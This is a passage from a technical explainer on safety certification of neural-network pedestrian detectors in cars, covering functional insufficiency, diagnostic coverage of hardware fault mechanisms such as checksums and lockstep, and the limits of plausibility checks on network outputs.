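The fit isn't perfect, though, because a typical systematic failure comes from an avoidable mistake, such as entering the wrong focal length, and the dark coat case may involve no such mistake. Even if the developers collected sensible data, labelled it correctly and followed every procedure, the network may still be unable to tell a dark coat from a dark hedge at dusk.

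For road vehicles, a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers this case under the name *functional insufficiency*. The system works as designed, but the design is inadequate for the situation. The inadequacy can be in the specification, for instance if nobody thought of children on sledges, or in performance, for instance if the camera or the network can't meet a requirement in low sun. A *triggering condition*, such as the low sun, turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. ISO 26262 instead addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems.

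The table below applies the three categories to the pedestrian detector.

| Event | What is wrong | What would remove it | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bit flips in the memory that holds the weights | A physical disturbance in one car | Reloading the weights | Random hardware failure |
| The software has the wrong focal length | A programmer's error, in every car | Correcting the value | Systematic failure |
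| The network ignores people with umbrellas, because a contractor labelled them as street furniture | An error in preparing the data, in every car | Correcting the labels and retraining | Systematic failure |
| The network misses a person in a dark coat at dusk | The design isn't good enough for the scene, in every car | More data, a better camera, or no automatic driving at dusk | Functional insufficiency |

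The last two rows are both wrong outputs in the sense used here, because the chip and the code work as built in each. The two can be hard to tell apart. If the training data contains no wheelchair users, one engineer may call that a gap in the specification and another careless data collection. The choice affects which standard's procedures they follow, but not whether the diagnostic tables apply, because neither a systematic failure nor a functional insufficiency has a hardware failure rate.

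The Bureau of Indian Standards also says that operating in complex, incompletely defined environments creates a new type of uncertainty, which falls outside the existing categories and beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments.

### Treating network errors as random failures

Some engineers would reject this classification because they regard a network's errors as probabilistic and therefore think a designer can assign them a rate.

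In *VEDLIoT*, a description of an EU research project on deep learning in connected devices, Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues (2022) write that standards based on IEC 61508 assume that software has only systematic faults. They argue that this assumption no longer holds because deep learning is probabilistic and nobody can guarantee that a network will perform as intended.

Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that training a network is a form of statistical fitting, like drawing a line through a set of points. The fitted parameters depend on the sample, so they are random, and decisions based on them have a probability of error. Under the standards, the development process for ordinary software is expected to make systematic failures rare enough to neglect. They consider this unrealistic for a network, so they argue that the designer should count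 its errors toward the allowed rate of dangerous random failures.

Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured value. It calls an object "left" if the value is at or below a threshold z. Values for true "left" objects follow a normal distribution with mean m_L and standard deviation σ_L. The probability of wrongly calling such an object "right" is

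α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L) / σ_L)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The designer doesn't know m_L and σ_L, and has to estimate them from training data. To be cautious, she uses the unfavourable end of a confidence interval for each, and adds a probability γ for each interval that the true value lies outside it. If calling a "left" object "right" is dangerous, the total to charge to the budget is α + 2γ.

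A SIL 1 function that acts on demand may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this 0.1 to the hardware and half to the algorithm. They then split the algorithm's 0.05 into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

An α of 0.025 puts the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the "left" mean, where a training sample of moderate size still has some data. At SIL 4 the limit is 0.0001, and the same split would put the threshold about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. Only one "left" object in 40,000 lies beyond that point, so the result would depend almost entirely on the assumption that the distribution is normal.

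The authors call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known. As a research challenge, they pose an only slightly harder problem, classifying two-dimensional points into two classes when the true model is unknown. A camera image, by comparison, has millions of dimensions. The authors ask what assumptions, checkable in practice, would allow a safety argument for a classifier of such points.

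The proposal has an advantage over calling the errors systematic, because it includes them in the calculation. If tests show that a network misses 2% of pedestrians, it would be strange to leave that rate out just because the development team followed the right procedures. But there are three reasons to doubt that these errors are random failures as the standards define them.

As the Bureau of Indian Standards notes, AI models are often deterministic even though their output seems probabilistic. The randomness comes mostly from which scenes the car meets. The same is true of many ordinary software bugs. A program that fails whenever it detects exactly 256 objects will fail at unpredictable times, and a large fleet would have a fairly steady number of these failures each year, but the standards still treat the bug as a systematic fault. Networks differ from ordinary software mainly in that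 their developers expect many such errors to remain.

The failure rate equation in ISO 26262-5 assumes that all failures are independent. That is roughly true of solder joints cracking in different cars, but a million cars with the same network weights share the same weaknesses, so many of them may fail together on a foggy evening.

A network's rate of wrong outputs changes with where and when people drive. Hardware failure rates also vary with conditions such as temperature, but engineers can use handbooks to adjust for those conditions. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that a network's performance can degrade as its inputs drift from the training data, for instance with the seasons.

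The technical report is cautious about statistical evaluation and describes extending random-failure assumptions to AI as relatively novel. Its assessment steps resemble those of Braband and Schäbe, in that the assessor analyses the model and then treats it as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour, but it leaves out the step that counts the errors towards the random-failure budget. It adds that such an evaluation gives a confidence interval for the error rate rather than a hard upper bound. The interval is valid only if the test data is sufficiently similar to what the system meets in use.

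Another way to get a rate is to define the function more precisely. The Bureau of Indian Standards cites IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people near machinery, as an example. A designer can break person detection down into measurable requirements, such as how many pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a given tolerance. These requirements apply whatever technology produces the value, including AI. An engineer can then count violations, which solves part of the specification problem. This approach probably works better for a scanner that has to stop a machine for any object in its path than for a network that has to tell a person from a life-size poster of one.

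### A rate without a detected fraction

Suppose the engineer accepts the proposal anyway, and long trials give her a reliable rate of one dangerous wrong output per 10,000 hours of driving, or 100,000 FIT. This is the denominator of the coverage formula, the total rate of dangerous failures. She still needs the numerator, the rate of dangerous wrong outputs that her monitor detects.

The trials don't show what fraction of the network's wrong outputs the monitor caught unless someone also recorded which ones set it off. If it caught 90% of them, 10,000 FIT would remain, compared with 95,000 FIT if it caught 5%. A low fraction is quite possible for the ten-metre check, because a pedestrian the network never detects has no position that could jump. The table rating can't be used as this fraction, because the committee chose it for sensors that drift, stick or go out of range.

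Putting both kinds of failure into one sum makes the problem more obvious. Assume that the hardware has 1,000 FIT of dangerous failures and the check really does detect 90% of them, but only 5% of the wrong outputs. The combined coverage is

(900 + 5,000) / (1,000 + 100,000) ≈ 5.8%

If network errors count as random failures, they belong in the denominator of the diagnostic coverage ratio, and here they outnumber hardware failures by a hundred to one. An engineer who counts them this way to justify 90% coverage could end up with a much lower figure.

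A rate per demand has the same gap. Braband and Schäbe's calculation includes no monitor, so it gives the probability of an error but not the fraction of errors detected. They also mention λ_AI, a measure similar to a hazard rate that Putzer proposed for AI in 2019, and object that it has no concise definition. Even if λ_AI were precisely defined, it would measure how often the AI fails, and a designer would still have to find out separately what fraction of those failures a monitor catches.

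Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid an extensive assessment. One is to keep AI out of safety-relevant functions. The other is to add a simple conventional system that checks every dangerous decision and blocks dangerous reactions. They require this system to have the necessary SIL itself and to take full responsibility for safety, and they don't set a percentage of errors it must detect. This requirement is much stronger than detecting 90% of the network's errors, and it can only be met where a simple algorithm can recognise a dangerous decision. If the network missed a pedestrian, for example, the simple system would have to detect the pedestrian itself.

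One of the monitors in *VEDLIoT* shows why the numerator needs its own evidence. A device periodically sends its inputs and outputs to a separate service, which uses its own copy of the network to verify the outputs. Kaiser and colleagues intend this to catch faults in how the device runs the network, such as hardware faults or attacks, and it should be good at that. But if the device is working correctly and the network misses a pedestrian, the copy will miss the same pedestrian and confirm the output.

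### Can anyone quantify measures against systematic failures?

Annex B of IEC 61508-2 says that a quantitative analysis is impossible, but this doesn't rule out a percentage for the wrong outputs that a particular monitor catches from a particular network. Annex B is about *avoiding* failures during development, through measures such as project management, structured design and inspection, whereas a monitor *controls* failures in a running system, which Annex A covers. It's hard to see how anyone could count the errors that good project management prevented, but an engineer can run a network on a set of recordings and count how many of its mistakes the monitor flagged.

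However, one of IEC's reasons, that a measure's effectiveness depends on the application, does apply to monitors. A general table is therefore unlikely to work, even if a future edition added a row for output monitors. For example, the ten-metre check might catch many wrong outputs from a network whose position estimates jump between frames, but almost none from a network that consistently fails to detect the same people.

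## Hardware faults in the chip that runs the network

The diagnostic coverage tables in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 were written for hardware, so the ratings fit best where a fault in the chip corrupts the pedestrian detector's output. The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards also has separate clauses on AI hardware issues (8.6) and on evaluating vulnerability to random hardware failures (9.4.4).

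The right mechanism depends on where the fault is and how long it lasts. A flipped bit in a stored weight can affect every image until the weight is corrected or reloaded. A flipped bit in an intermediate result affects only the current image. A permanent defect, such as a multiplier with one output line stuck at 0, affects every calculation that uses that multiplier.

| Mechanism | Rating in ISO 26262-5 | Flipped stored weight | Flipped intermediate result | Defective multiplier |
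| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error-correcting code on the weights | None (Part 11 covers memory) | Yes | No | No |
| Same network run twice on one processor | None given | Not if both runs read the same copy | Yes | No |
| Same network run twice, plus a run on known inputs | Medium | Often | Yes | Often |
| Dual-core lockstep | High | Not if both cores read the same copy | Yes | Yes |
| Checksum on matrix multiplication | Nearest: coded processing, high | If the error is large enough and the weight sums are older than the fault | If the error is large enough | Usually |
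| Self-test with known inputs | Medium | Often | No | Often |
| Limits on activations | Nearest: diversified software, high | If it produces a very large value | If it produces a very large value | If it produces a very large value |

### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code (ECC) stores a few extra bits with each word of memory. A common version can correct any single flipped bit in a word and detect any two. ECC suits network weights well because they fill a lot of memory and never change while the car is driving.

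The code protects a weight only while it is in memory. A fault in the multiplier can still give a wrong product after the processor has read the weight correctly. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) notes that memory protection also takes up chip area and computing time, so designers often apply it only to selected blocks, and that it typically can't correct several bit flips at once.

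The ECC logic that encodes and decodes the words can fail too. ISO suggests testing it by reading back words that contain deliberate errors, but this test does not cover soft errors in the logic. In fault-injection tests on a redundant network accelerator for satellites, *Safe-NEureka* (2026) traces the remaining wrong results in memory to faults in the voting circuits or the ECC logic.

### Running the same network twice

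ISO 26262's processor table gives a high rating to "software diversified redundancy (one hardware channel)". That rating is for two different programs, for example one that calculates A + B = C and another that checks C − B = A, so it doesn't cover running the same network twice on each image and comparing the results.

Clause D.2.3.4 of ISO 26262-5 separately addresses using an exact copy of the program or running the same program twice, which covers only soft errors. If a cosmic ray flips a bit during one run, the same flip is very unlikely in the other, so the results differ. But a multiplier with a stuck line makes the same mistake in both runs, so comparing the results does not reveal the fault.

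ISO states that a designer can achieve medium coverage (90%) by running the code a third time on known inputs and comparing the outputs with stored expected values. For the pedestrian detector, the known input could be a stored street scene. The stuck line would then make the output differ from the stored answer, if the scene makes the network use that line.

Suppose the processor has 1,000 FIT of dangerous failures, of which 700 are soft errors and 300 are permanent defects. If two runs catch all the soft errors, the coverage is 70%. If the run on the stored scene also catches 200 FIT of the defects, coverage rises to 90%. On a chip with 300 FIT of soft errors and 700 FIT of defects, the same two mechanisms would achieve about 77%, assuming they still catch all the soft errors and two-thirds of the defects. The engineer therefore needs the split for her own chip before she can rely on the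 medium rating.

Two identical copies of a network raise some further problems:

- If both runs read the same stored weights, a flipped weight affects both in the same way, even though it is a soft error. The weights need an error-correcting code, or each run needs its own copy in a different part of memory. ISO mentions different memory ranges as a way to increase coverage.
- The comparison expects exact agreement, but floating-point results can depend on the order of the additions. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, ran 44 test cases repeatedly on an NVIDIA T4 graphics processor (GPU) and got bit-for-bit identical results in all of them. He warns that this holds only for that combination of GPU, driver and software. If the runs do differ slightly, the comparison needs a tolerance.
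- ISO requires the program to preserve any history that it uses. A network that processes single images has none, but a tracker that combines the last ten frames does, and the second run has to start from the same stored state as the first.
- The run on known inputs has to happen often enough. At 30 images per second, one test run every second adds only one run to the 60 that the car already needs. But a defect could then go undetected for up to a second, which may be too long at motorway speed.

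Running the copies on two separate processors avoids the problem of the shared multiplier. ISO's row for that arrangement is reciprocal comparison by software, with a high rating. Neither arrangement can detect a wrong output. (Differently trained networks are another matter.)

### Lockstep

Dual-core lockstep compares the two cores' results in hardware at every step, without a second program. Clause D.2.3.6 of ISO 26262-5 allows the second core to run a fixed period behind the first. The delay makes a shared cause, such as a brief dip in the supply voltage, less likely to corrupt both results in the same way, because the cores are at different points in the calculation when it occurs.

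The two cores share a chip, and usually a clock, a power supply and some memory. If both read a flipped weight from the same memory, they compute the same wrong result and the comparison misses the fault. ISO expects a good design to address common cause failures such as a failed clock. When software compares the results of two cores on one processor, ISO asks for an analysis of common causes from the shared die and package. An engineer who claims 99% diagnostic coverage for lockstep has to show what protects the shared parts, and that figure for the cores doesn't extend to the memory.

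Lockstep also uses two processors to get the performance of one, which is a large overhead for a chip big enough to run a modern network. The certified examples are smaller. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) reports that Andes Technology announced an ASIL D certification for its D45-SE processor in 2025. The D45-SE is a general-purpose core that combines lockstep with error-correcting codes and protection for its internal connections. If the network runs on a separate accelerator beside such a core, the accelerator needs its own coverage analysis.

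### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, with the learned weights as one of the matrices. A checksum can test the result without repeating the whole calculation. Engineers call this *algorithm-based fault tolerance*.

In a 2×2 example, the inputs are A = [1 2; 3 4], the weights are B = [5 6; 7 8], and the correct product is C = [19 22; 43 50]. Semicolons separate the rows.

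1. Add up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15.
2. Multiply A by these two sums. The first row gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and the second gives 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
3. Add up each row of C. The sums are 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93, so they match.

If a flipped bit turns the 50 into 58, the second row of C adds up to 101 instead of 93, so the check detects an error of +8 in that row.

*V-ABFT* (2026) describes a further sum that can locate the error by weighting each entry by its column number. The second row should give 1 × 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, which the processor can again calculate from A and B alone. The corrupted row gives 1 × 43 + 2 × 58 = 159. The difference of 16 is twice the difference of 8 in the unweighted sum, so the error is in column 2, and subtracting 8 from that entry restores the 50.

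For large matrices the check takes little arithmetic. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the simple row check needs about 50 million operations. The check can take longer than these counts suggest, because it also has to read the matrices from memory. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) points out that memory access is already the bottleneck when large language models run.

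The check misses errors that cancel out. If one fault turns the 43 into 35 and another turns the 50 into 58, the row still adds up to 93. It also misses a flipped weight if the processor calculates the sums of B after the flip, because both sides of the comparison then use the same wrong weight. The weights are fixed, so the designer can avoid this by calculating the sums in advance from weights known to be correct. The check covers only the multiplication, so the steps between multiplications need other protection.

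In integer arithmetic, the two sums are equal when there is no fault, so a mismatch reveals any single corrupted entry. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the sums differ slightly even on a fault-free chip, so the designer has to set a threshold for how large a difference counts as a fault.

Khosla measured this effect in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning. It has one sign bit, eight exponent bits for the size of the number and seven mantissa bits for its digits. He set the threshold so that a healthy chip would raise a false alarm in about one multiplication in a million, then flipped bits in the finished products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent (76%), below the 90% target he had set before collecting data. It caught 155 of 200 sign flips. When he flipped one or more of the three lowest mantissa bits,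 it caught none of 600 cases.

If all 16 bits were equally likely to flip, these figures imply that the check would catch at most about 68% of single flips, even if it caught every flip in the remaining four bits. That could underestimate diagnostic coverage, which counts only dangerous failures. A flip in the lowest mantissa bits changed an entry by 0.4% to 3%, and many networks would probably give the same answer despite such a change. But the engineer would have to show this for her own network.

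A test on real faulty hardware gave a less favourable result. Khosla cites Ma and colleagues (2025), who tried a checksum on 15 production machines with known silent errors, and it missed the errors on 14. They used 32-bit arithmetic, which has much smaller rounding errors, and concluded that the real errors were small enough to look like rounding.

The closest entry in ISO's processor table is *coded processing*, which D.2.3.6 includes under hardware redundancy with a high rating. It means building error-detecting codes into the calculation. ISO expects this to work well only for very small processors and parts such as the arithmetic unit, and notes that a designer may need a detailed analysis to prove the coverage. A designer who uses integer arithmetic could make a good case for a high figure for the multiplication hardware. The bfloat16 results would not support even a medium figure without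 evidence that the missed bit flips are harmless.

Some researchers have built diagnostics for matrix multiplication with the two standards in mind. In *Towards functional safety compliance of matrix–matrix multiplication for machine learning-based autonomous systems* (2021), Fernández, Perez and colleagues rewrote the multiplication function to follow the standards' recommended programming practices and added checksum-based diagnostics. They measured the coverage and the slowdown on an ARM R5 core, then adapted the function to an Intel i7 processor. In *On the Safe Deployment of Matrix Multiplication in Massively Parallel Safety-Related Systems* (2022), Fernández and another group of colleagues used an NVIDIA Xavier NX GPU. They added a catalogue of diagnostics for permanent and transient errors, down to single arithmetic operations, and measured the achievable coverage for typical matrix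 sizes.

Such work lets a designer claim diagnostic coverage for one function on one kind of chip, using the measured figure as the rationale ISO 26262 calls for. The designer still has to add up the failure rates of everything else the network uses.

### Self-tests with known inputs

A self-test runs the hardware on an input whose correct output is known. ISO 26262 rates the diagnostic coverage of software self-tests of a processor as medium, and describes a test with at least one pattern for each instruction. It warns that working out how many of the chip's gates such a test covers "typically requires extensive fault simulation".

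*Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) reports such a simulation for a network accelerator. The accelerator uses a systolic array, a grid of small units that multiply and add as data moves through it. The simulated array was 8 × 8 and designed to skip zero weights. Each time the array loads a new block of weights, the test sends four known inputs through it before the real calculation starts. One input, all ones, makes each column output the sum of its weights, which the hardware compares with a stored sum. The other inputs test inverted values, the circuits that choose which input goes with which weight, and the registers that pass inputs along the rows.

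The study simulated single stuck-at faults throughout the array's circuit while it processed the weights of three image-recognition networks. The tests found 94.2% of the faults with ResNet50, 94.3% with DenseNet121 and 94.1% with VGG16. With ResNet50, the figure rose from 88.7% after the first layer, because different weights exercise different parts of the circuit, and levelled off after the seventh.

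The 94% figure is high enough for a medium claim but does not by itself justify one, because it counts every fault equally instead of weighting the dangerous ones by their rates. It also covers only stuck-at faults, which for memory support no more than a low claim under IEC 61508. The test can't find a soft error that occurs after it has finished, so the designer would need to combine the test with a mechanism that works during the calculation, such as a checksum.

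### Limits on activations

An *activation* is an intermediate value that one layer of a network passes to the next. On a fault-free chip, activations stay within a range the designer can measure in advance. A flipped exponent bit can turn 0.5 into roughly 10^38, and the error then spreads through the following layers. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) introduced a method called Ranger, which reduces such values to the limit of the normal range.

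Geissler and colleagues tested whether limits of this kind could support a safety case. They measured the normal ranges of values in three image classifiers on about 143,000 training images, then flipped single bits at random while the classifiers ran on 1,000 test images. Only 1.3% to 2.4% of the flips made a network misclassify an image it would otherwise have classified correctly. The limits flagged about 99% or more of these harmful flips, whether the flipped bit was in a weight or an intermediate result.

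The paper also tests several ways of correcting the values without stopping to report a fault. The best ones, such as replacing an excessive value with zero, reduced the number of changed classes by a factor of at least 38, which means they controlled about 97% of the harmful flips. A designer could use this figure under ISO 26262 for a car that keeps driving, because that standard counts controlled failures towards coverage, while IEC 61508 counts only detected ones.

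In a further test with traffic-camera images, flips in intermediate results most often caused the network to label a road user as background. A chip fault can therefore produce the same outcome as the dark coat, a pedestrian missing from the output, but the limits catch only the chip fault. Before injecting any faults, Geissler and colleagues checked that the limits raised no alarm on the test images. They hadn't removed images that the networks got wrong from the main test set, so the limits very likely flagged none of those mistakes in the experiment that gave 99% for chip faults.

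The ISO 26262 coverage tables have no row for activation limits. The nearest row is diversified software, which allows the redundant path to be as simple as a magnitude check on the main calculation. Geissler and colleagues don't claim a table rating. Their result supports a high coverage figure for random bit flips in the weights and layer outputs of these networks, in a number format with eight exponent bits. Almost all the harmful flips in weights were in the highest exponent bit, so the figure doesn't apply to a network that uses 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. They also injected the flips in software, so the result doesn't cover permanent defects or faults in the circuits that control the calculation.

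### Flips that do no harm

Some 98% of random flips in that experiment left the prediction unchanged, and a designer will want credit for this. ISO's more detailed formula for residual faults allows it. With a single failure mode, and assuming that any fault that isn't safe can violate the safety goal by itself, the formula reduces to

λ_RF = λ × (1 − F_safe) × (1 − K)

where F_safe is the fraction of faults that are safe and K is the fraction of the others that the mechanism covers. For a memory with 1,000 FIT, a safe fraction of 98% and coverage of 99%, the residual rate is 0.2 FIT. Without the safe fraction it would be 10 FIT.

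The safe fraction needs its own evidence. Geissler and colleagues measured it per image, but a weight with a flipped bit can stay in memory for a whole drive. At 30 images per second, the network processes 108,000 images an hour with that weight, and a flip that is harmless in one scene may make the network miss a pedestrian in another. The fraction of flips that are safe for the whole drive is therefore smaller than the per-image fraction.

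Diagnostic coverage must also exclude harmless bit flips. If 98% of flips are harmless and a check catches 60% of the rest, the diagnostic coverage is 60%. Counting the harmless flips as covered would give 99.2%, which is a legitimate value for the single-point fault metric because that metric includes safe faults.

Researchers who protect only part of a network rely on the same effect. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) reports that in one small image classifier, checking about 25% of the multiplications in the final, densely connected layers caught every misclassification that the injected faults caused. It warns against using its thresholds for other networks. *Not All Errors Are Equal* proposes checksums for selected layers of a language model and reports high "fault coverage", but defines it as the fraction of lost accuracy that the protection recovers. An engineer can't claim that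 number as diagnostic coverage, which is a fraction of a failure rate.

### Accelerators

ISO 26262 describes processor diagnostics in terms of registers, instruction decoders and arithmetic units. An accelerator may have thousands of multipliers, many small memories and a controller that moves data between them. The general techniques still work, but a designer who takes a rating from the processor table has to show that it holds for these parts and their failure rates.

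In the unprotected version of the accelerator in *Safe-NEureka*, controller faults that had any visible effect mostly produced wrong results and seldom made the chip hang. A watchdog timer, which detects when a chip stops responding, would miss most of these faults. A checksum might also miss a fault that makes the controller fetch the wrong image, if the multipliers then process that image correctly.

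A designer who buys a chip off the shelf may not know its failure modes. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) found only one short earlier paper on how that accelerator's processor behaves under faults. The earlier paper showed that electromagnetic disturbances can cause errors but did not describe the kinds of error. The designer would have to get the failure modes, and each one's share of failures, from the manufacturer or investigate the faults herself.

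## Plausibility checks on inputs and outputs

The engineer's ten-metre check is about the simplest possible monitor for a network, and several table rows in ISO 26262-5 seem to describe it. Their diagnostic coverage ratings range from low to high, so the choice of row alone could change the undetected failure rate in her analysis by a factor of 40.

### What the rows describe

The *sensor valid range* row has a low rating and applies to sensors that report a voltage. ISO 26262 describes limiting valid readings to the middle of the electrical range. On a five-volt supply, for example, a designer might use only 0.5 to 4.5 volts. A short to ground then gives about 0 volts and a short to the supply about 5. The check can detect these expected faults because their voltages fall in the parts of the range that the designer left unused.

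The *sensor rationality check* has a medium rating. It compares two or more sensors that measure different properties, after a model has converted their readings into the same quantity. In ISO's example, the throttle position, manifold pressure and mass air flow of a petrol engine each give an estimate of the air flow, so a sensor that has drifted will disagree with the others. The engineer was most likely to pick this row, but her check doesn't fit ISO's description because it has only one source of information, comparing the network's current output with its output a moment earlier.

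*Failure detection by on-line monitoring* fits better. One of ISO's examples is a parameter that is inconsistent with the vehicle's speed, and a pedestrian who appears to jump ten metres is similarly inconsistent. But ISO rates this technique low for both sensors and E/E systems, so she could claim 60% under the best-fitting row. IEC allows up to 90% for a function that works continuously, if the failure detection achieves that coverage. Both figures measure the share of hardware failures detected.

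These rows fit a check on the network's *input* better, because the camera is a sensor. A frozen camera produces identical consecutive images, and one that loses its signal may produce black ones. Both faults are easy to test for, and a designer can count how many camera faults her tests catch. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for doing this, with 94 routines that add faults to recorded sensor data, 41 of them for cameras. To calculate a coverage figure, she would also need the rate of each fault.

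The image of the person in the dark coat would pass these input checks, because it is an ordinary picture of a street at dusk. (Learned detectors of unfamiliar scenes are a different kind of monitor, with a section of their own.)

### The sentence about rate limits

Clause D.2.3.4 of ISO 26262-5 contains the most tempting sentence for the engineer. The clause describes software diversified redundancy on one processor, where one program does the main calculation and a second verifies it. The second "can be as simple as a magnitude or rate-limit check". The ten-metre check is a rate-limit check, and the processor table rates this technique high. She could apparently raise her claim from 90% to 99% by using that table instead of the sensor table, without changing the design.

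The technique's stated aim is to detect failures in the processing unit. A limit on the output will catch a flipped bit that moves a pedestrian from 20 metres away to 20,000. But a check with a ten-metre threshold will miss a five-metre error that the network makes while the processor is working correctly, and the technique's table row does not cover such errors.

Even for processor faults, the rating depends on "the quality of the diversification". A simple limit check can justify a high rating when the hazard is itself an excessive value. For example, if a motor controller is dangerous only when it commands too much torque, any processor fault that causes the hazard must push the command above the safe limit, and a check at that limit will detect it.

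A pedestrian detector can also be dangerous when it misses someone. Geissler and colleagues found that a flipped bit can cause a network to classify a road user as background. A rate limit on the positions of the remaining pedestrians would not catch this if the network had never reported the missing person. So the engineer's check may fall well short of 99% coverage even for the faults this row is about, and she would need to inject faults into her own network to measure the shortfall.

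### Deriving a coverage figure for two sensors

A designer can calculate the coverage of a plausibility check if the right information is available. In *Calculation of Failure Detection Probability on Safety Mechanisms of Correlated Sensor Signals*, Granig, Hammerschmidt and Zangl (2017) do this for pairs of linear sensors, such as those that measure steering torque or the position of a throttle valve. The two sensors measure the same quantity, and a check reports an error if their outputs differ too much. ISO 26262 calls this technique *sensor correlation* and rates its diagnostic coverage high.

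The calculation starts from typical probability distributions of failures in the analogue and digital parts of the sensors, and includes drift with temperature and age. A simplified version, for errors in one direction only, is

DC = P(e − d > T | e > S)

where e is the error of the failed sensor, d is the drift of the healthy one, T is the difference at which the check raises an alarm, and S is the smallest dangerous error. The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula gives the probability of an alarm among dangerous errors only.

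Suppose a steering-torque reading becomes dangerous when it is more than 5% of full scale too high, so S = 5%. Each healthy sensor can drift by 4% in either direction, so two healthy sensors can differ by up to 8%. The designer sets T = 8% to avoid false alarms. The table shows the coverage for two invented failure distributions.

| How the sensor fails | Coverage if the healthy sensor is exact | Coverage if the healthy sensor reads 4% high |
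| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital fault: any error from 0% to 50% is equally likely | 93% | 84% |
| Analogue fault: small errors are likeliest (exponential distribution, mean 5%) | 55% | 25% |

If the healthy sensor is exact, the check catches errors above 8%. Dangerous errors from the digital fault range from 5% to 50%, so the check catches 42/45 of them, or 93%. The same check catches only 55% of the dangerous errors from the analogue fault, because far more of them fall between 5% and 8%. If 80% of the dangerous failures are digital and 20% analogue, the overall coverage is 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 55%, or about 86%. This is well below the 99% in the table, though a designer with more stable sensors could lower the threshold and get much closer.

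Aerospace engineers have made similar calculations. In *A Probabilistic Method for Certification of Analytically Redundant Systems*, Hu and Seiler compute the exact failure rate per hour of a system with two redundant hardware components and an algorithm that detects faults and switches between the components. Their method also assumes that the designer knows how the components fail.

For the pedestrian detector, the engineer can obtain nearly all of these inputs. She chooses the threshold T. A hazard analysis can give her S, the smallest dangerous position error, and test drives show how much the reported positions vary when nothing is wrong. But she does not know the distribution of e, which describes how often the network misplaces people by one metre, five metres or twenty. In the example above, changing that distribution alone changed the coverage from 93% to 55%.

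The error e is undefined for some wrong outputs. If the network doesn't report a pedestrian, there is no reported position to subtract from the true one.

### What the checks catch in a pedestrian detector

Suppose the network reports a pedestrian moving at 60 metres per second. This is impossible, but at 30 images per second the pedestrian moves only two metres between images, so the ten-metre check would accept it. An engineer could lower the limit to half a metre per image, which still allows for a sprinter. But a camera's estimate of the distance to someone far away may vary by more than that between images, and the car would then keep slowing down unnecessarily.

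A better design measures the movement over ten images, or a third of a second. In that time the impossible pedestrian covers 20 metres and a sprinter about 3.5, so a limit of 10 metres separates them easily.

The check runs 108,000 times an hour, so a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would slow the car down about 11 times an hour. Designers therefore tend to set wide limits, which let more wrong outputs through.

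A second rule could raise an alarm when a pedestrian vanishes from the middle of the view. People also vanish when they walk behind a van, so the rule needs an exception for anyone close to an object that could hide them. But then it will also raise no alarm if the network loses a person standing in front of the van.

If the network never detects the person in the dark coat, its output shows an empty road in every image. A plausibility check then has no speed to test and no disappearance to flag, and an empty road is itself plausible. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar object detectors, similarly notes that a missed object may leave no candidate detection whose confidence a monitor could examine.

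The three cases follow from one property of such checks. Call the set of outputs that the check permits A. The check's coverage of wrong outputs is the probability that a dangerous wrong output lies outside A:

C = P(y ∉ A | y is a dangerous wrong output)

To avoid any false alarms, the set of accepted outputs, A, must contain every output that is correct in some scene. A check on the output alone therefore can't catch a wrong output that would be correct in another scene. For example, "no pedestrians" is correct for much of a typical drive, so A must include it. The engineer can't reserve that output to indicate a network failure, as the designer of a voltage sensor could reserve part of its range for faults.

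The same applies to a sequence of outputs. If the network places a pedestrian 20 metres too far away in every image, the reported path is still smooth and believable. A designer can make A smaller by testing values against each other. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that does this for speed. If the reported speed is too high by a constant amount, the apparent acceleration is zero, so a limit on acceleration never triggers. The monitor also uses the speed to predict the object's next position, which then doesn't match the reported one. An error that affects position and speed consistently can still pass.

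| Wrong output | Speed limit over ten images | Rule against vanishing | Comparison with lidar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian moves at 60 metres per second | Yes | No | Usually |
| Pedestrian disappears in open view | No | Yes | Usually |
| Pedestrian is always 20 metres too far away | No | No | Usually |
| Pedestrian never appears in the output | No | No | If the lidar detects the person |

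### Checking against the measurements

A check gets past this limit when it uses separate information about the scene in front of the car, such as the raw sensor data. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) starts from the position, size and heading that a network reports for another vehicle. A physical model calculates the radar echoes that such a vehicle should produce, including which edges are visible and the characteristic signal of turning wheels. The check compares the expected echoes with the measured ones and corrects the heading if they don't match.

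On 1,192 real radar frames, the correction improved heading accuracy by about 19% compared with the network alone. This is good evidence that a physics-based check can remove errors that a fixed limit would accept, because a wrong heading often looks plausible until it is compared with the radar echoes. But the 19% is a change in accuracy and doesn't measure the share of dangerous headings that the check detected. The method also works only on vehicles the network has reported, so it can't detect that the network missed one.

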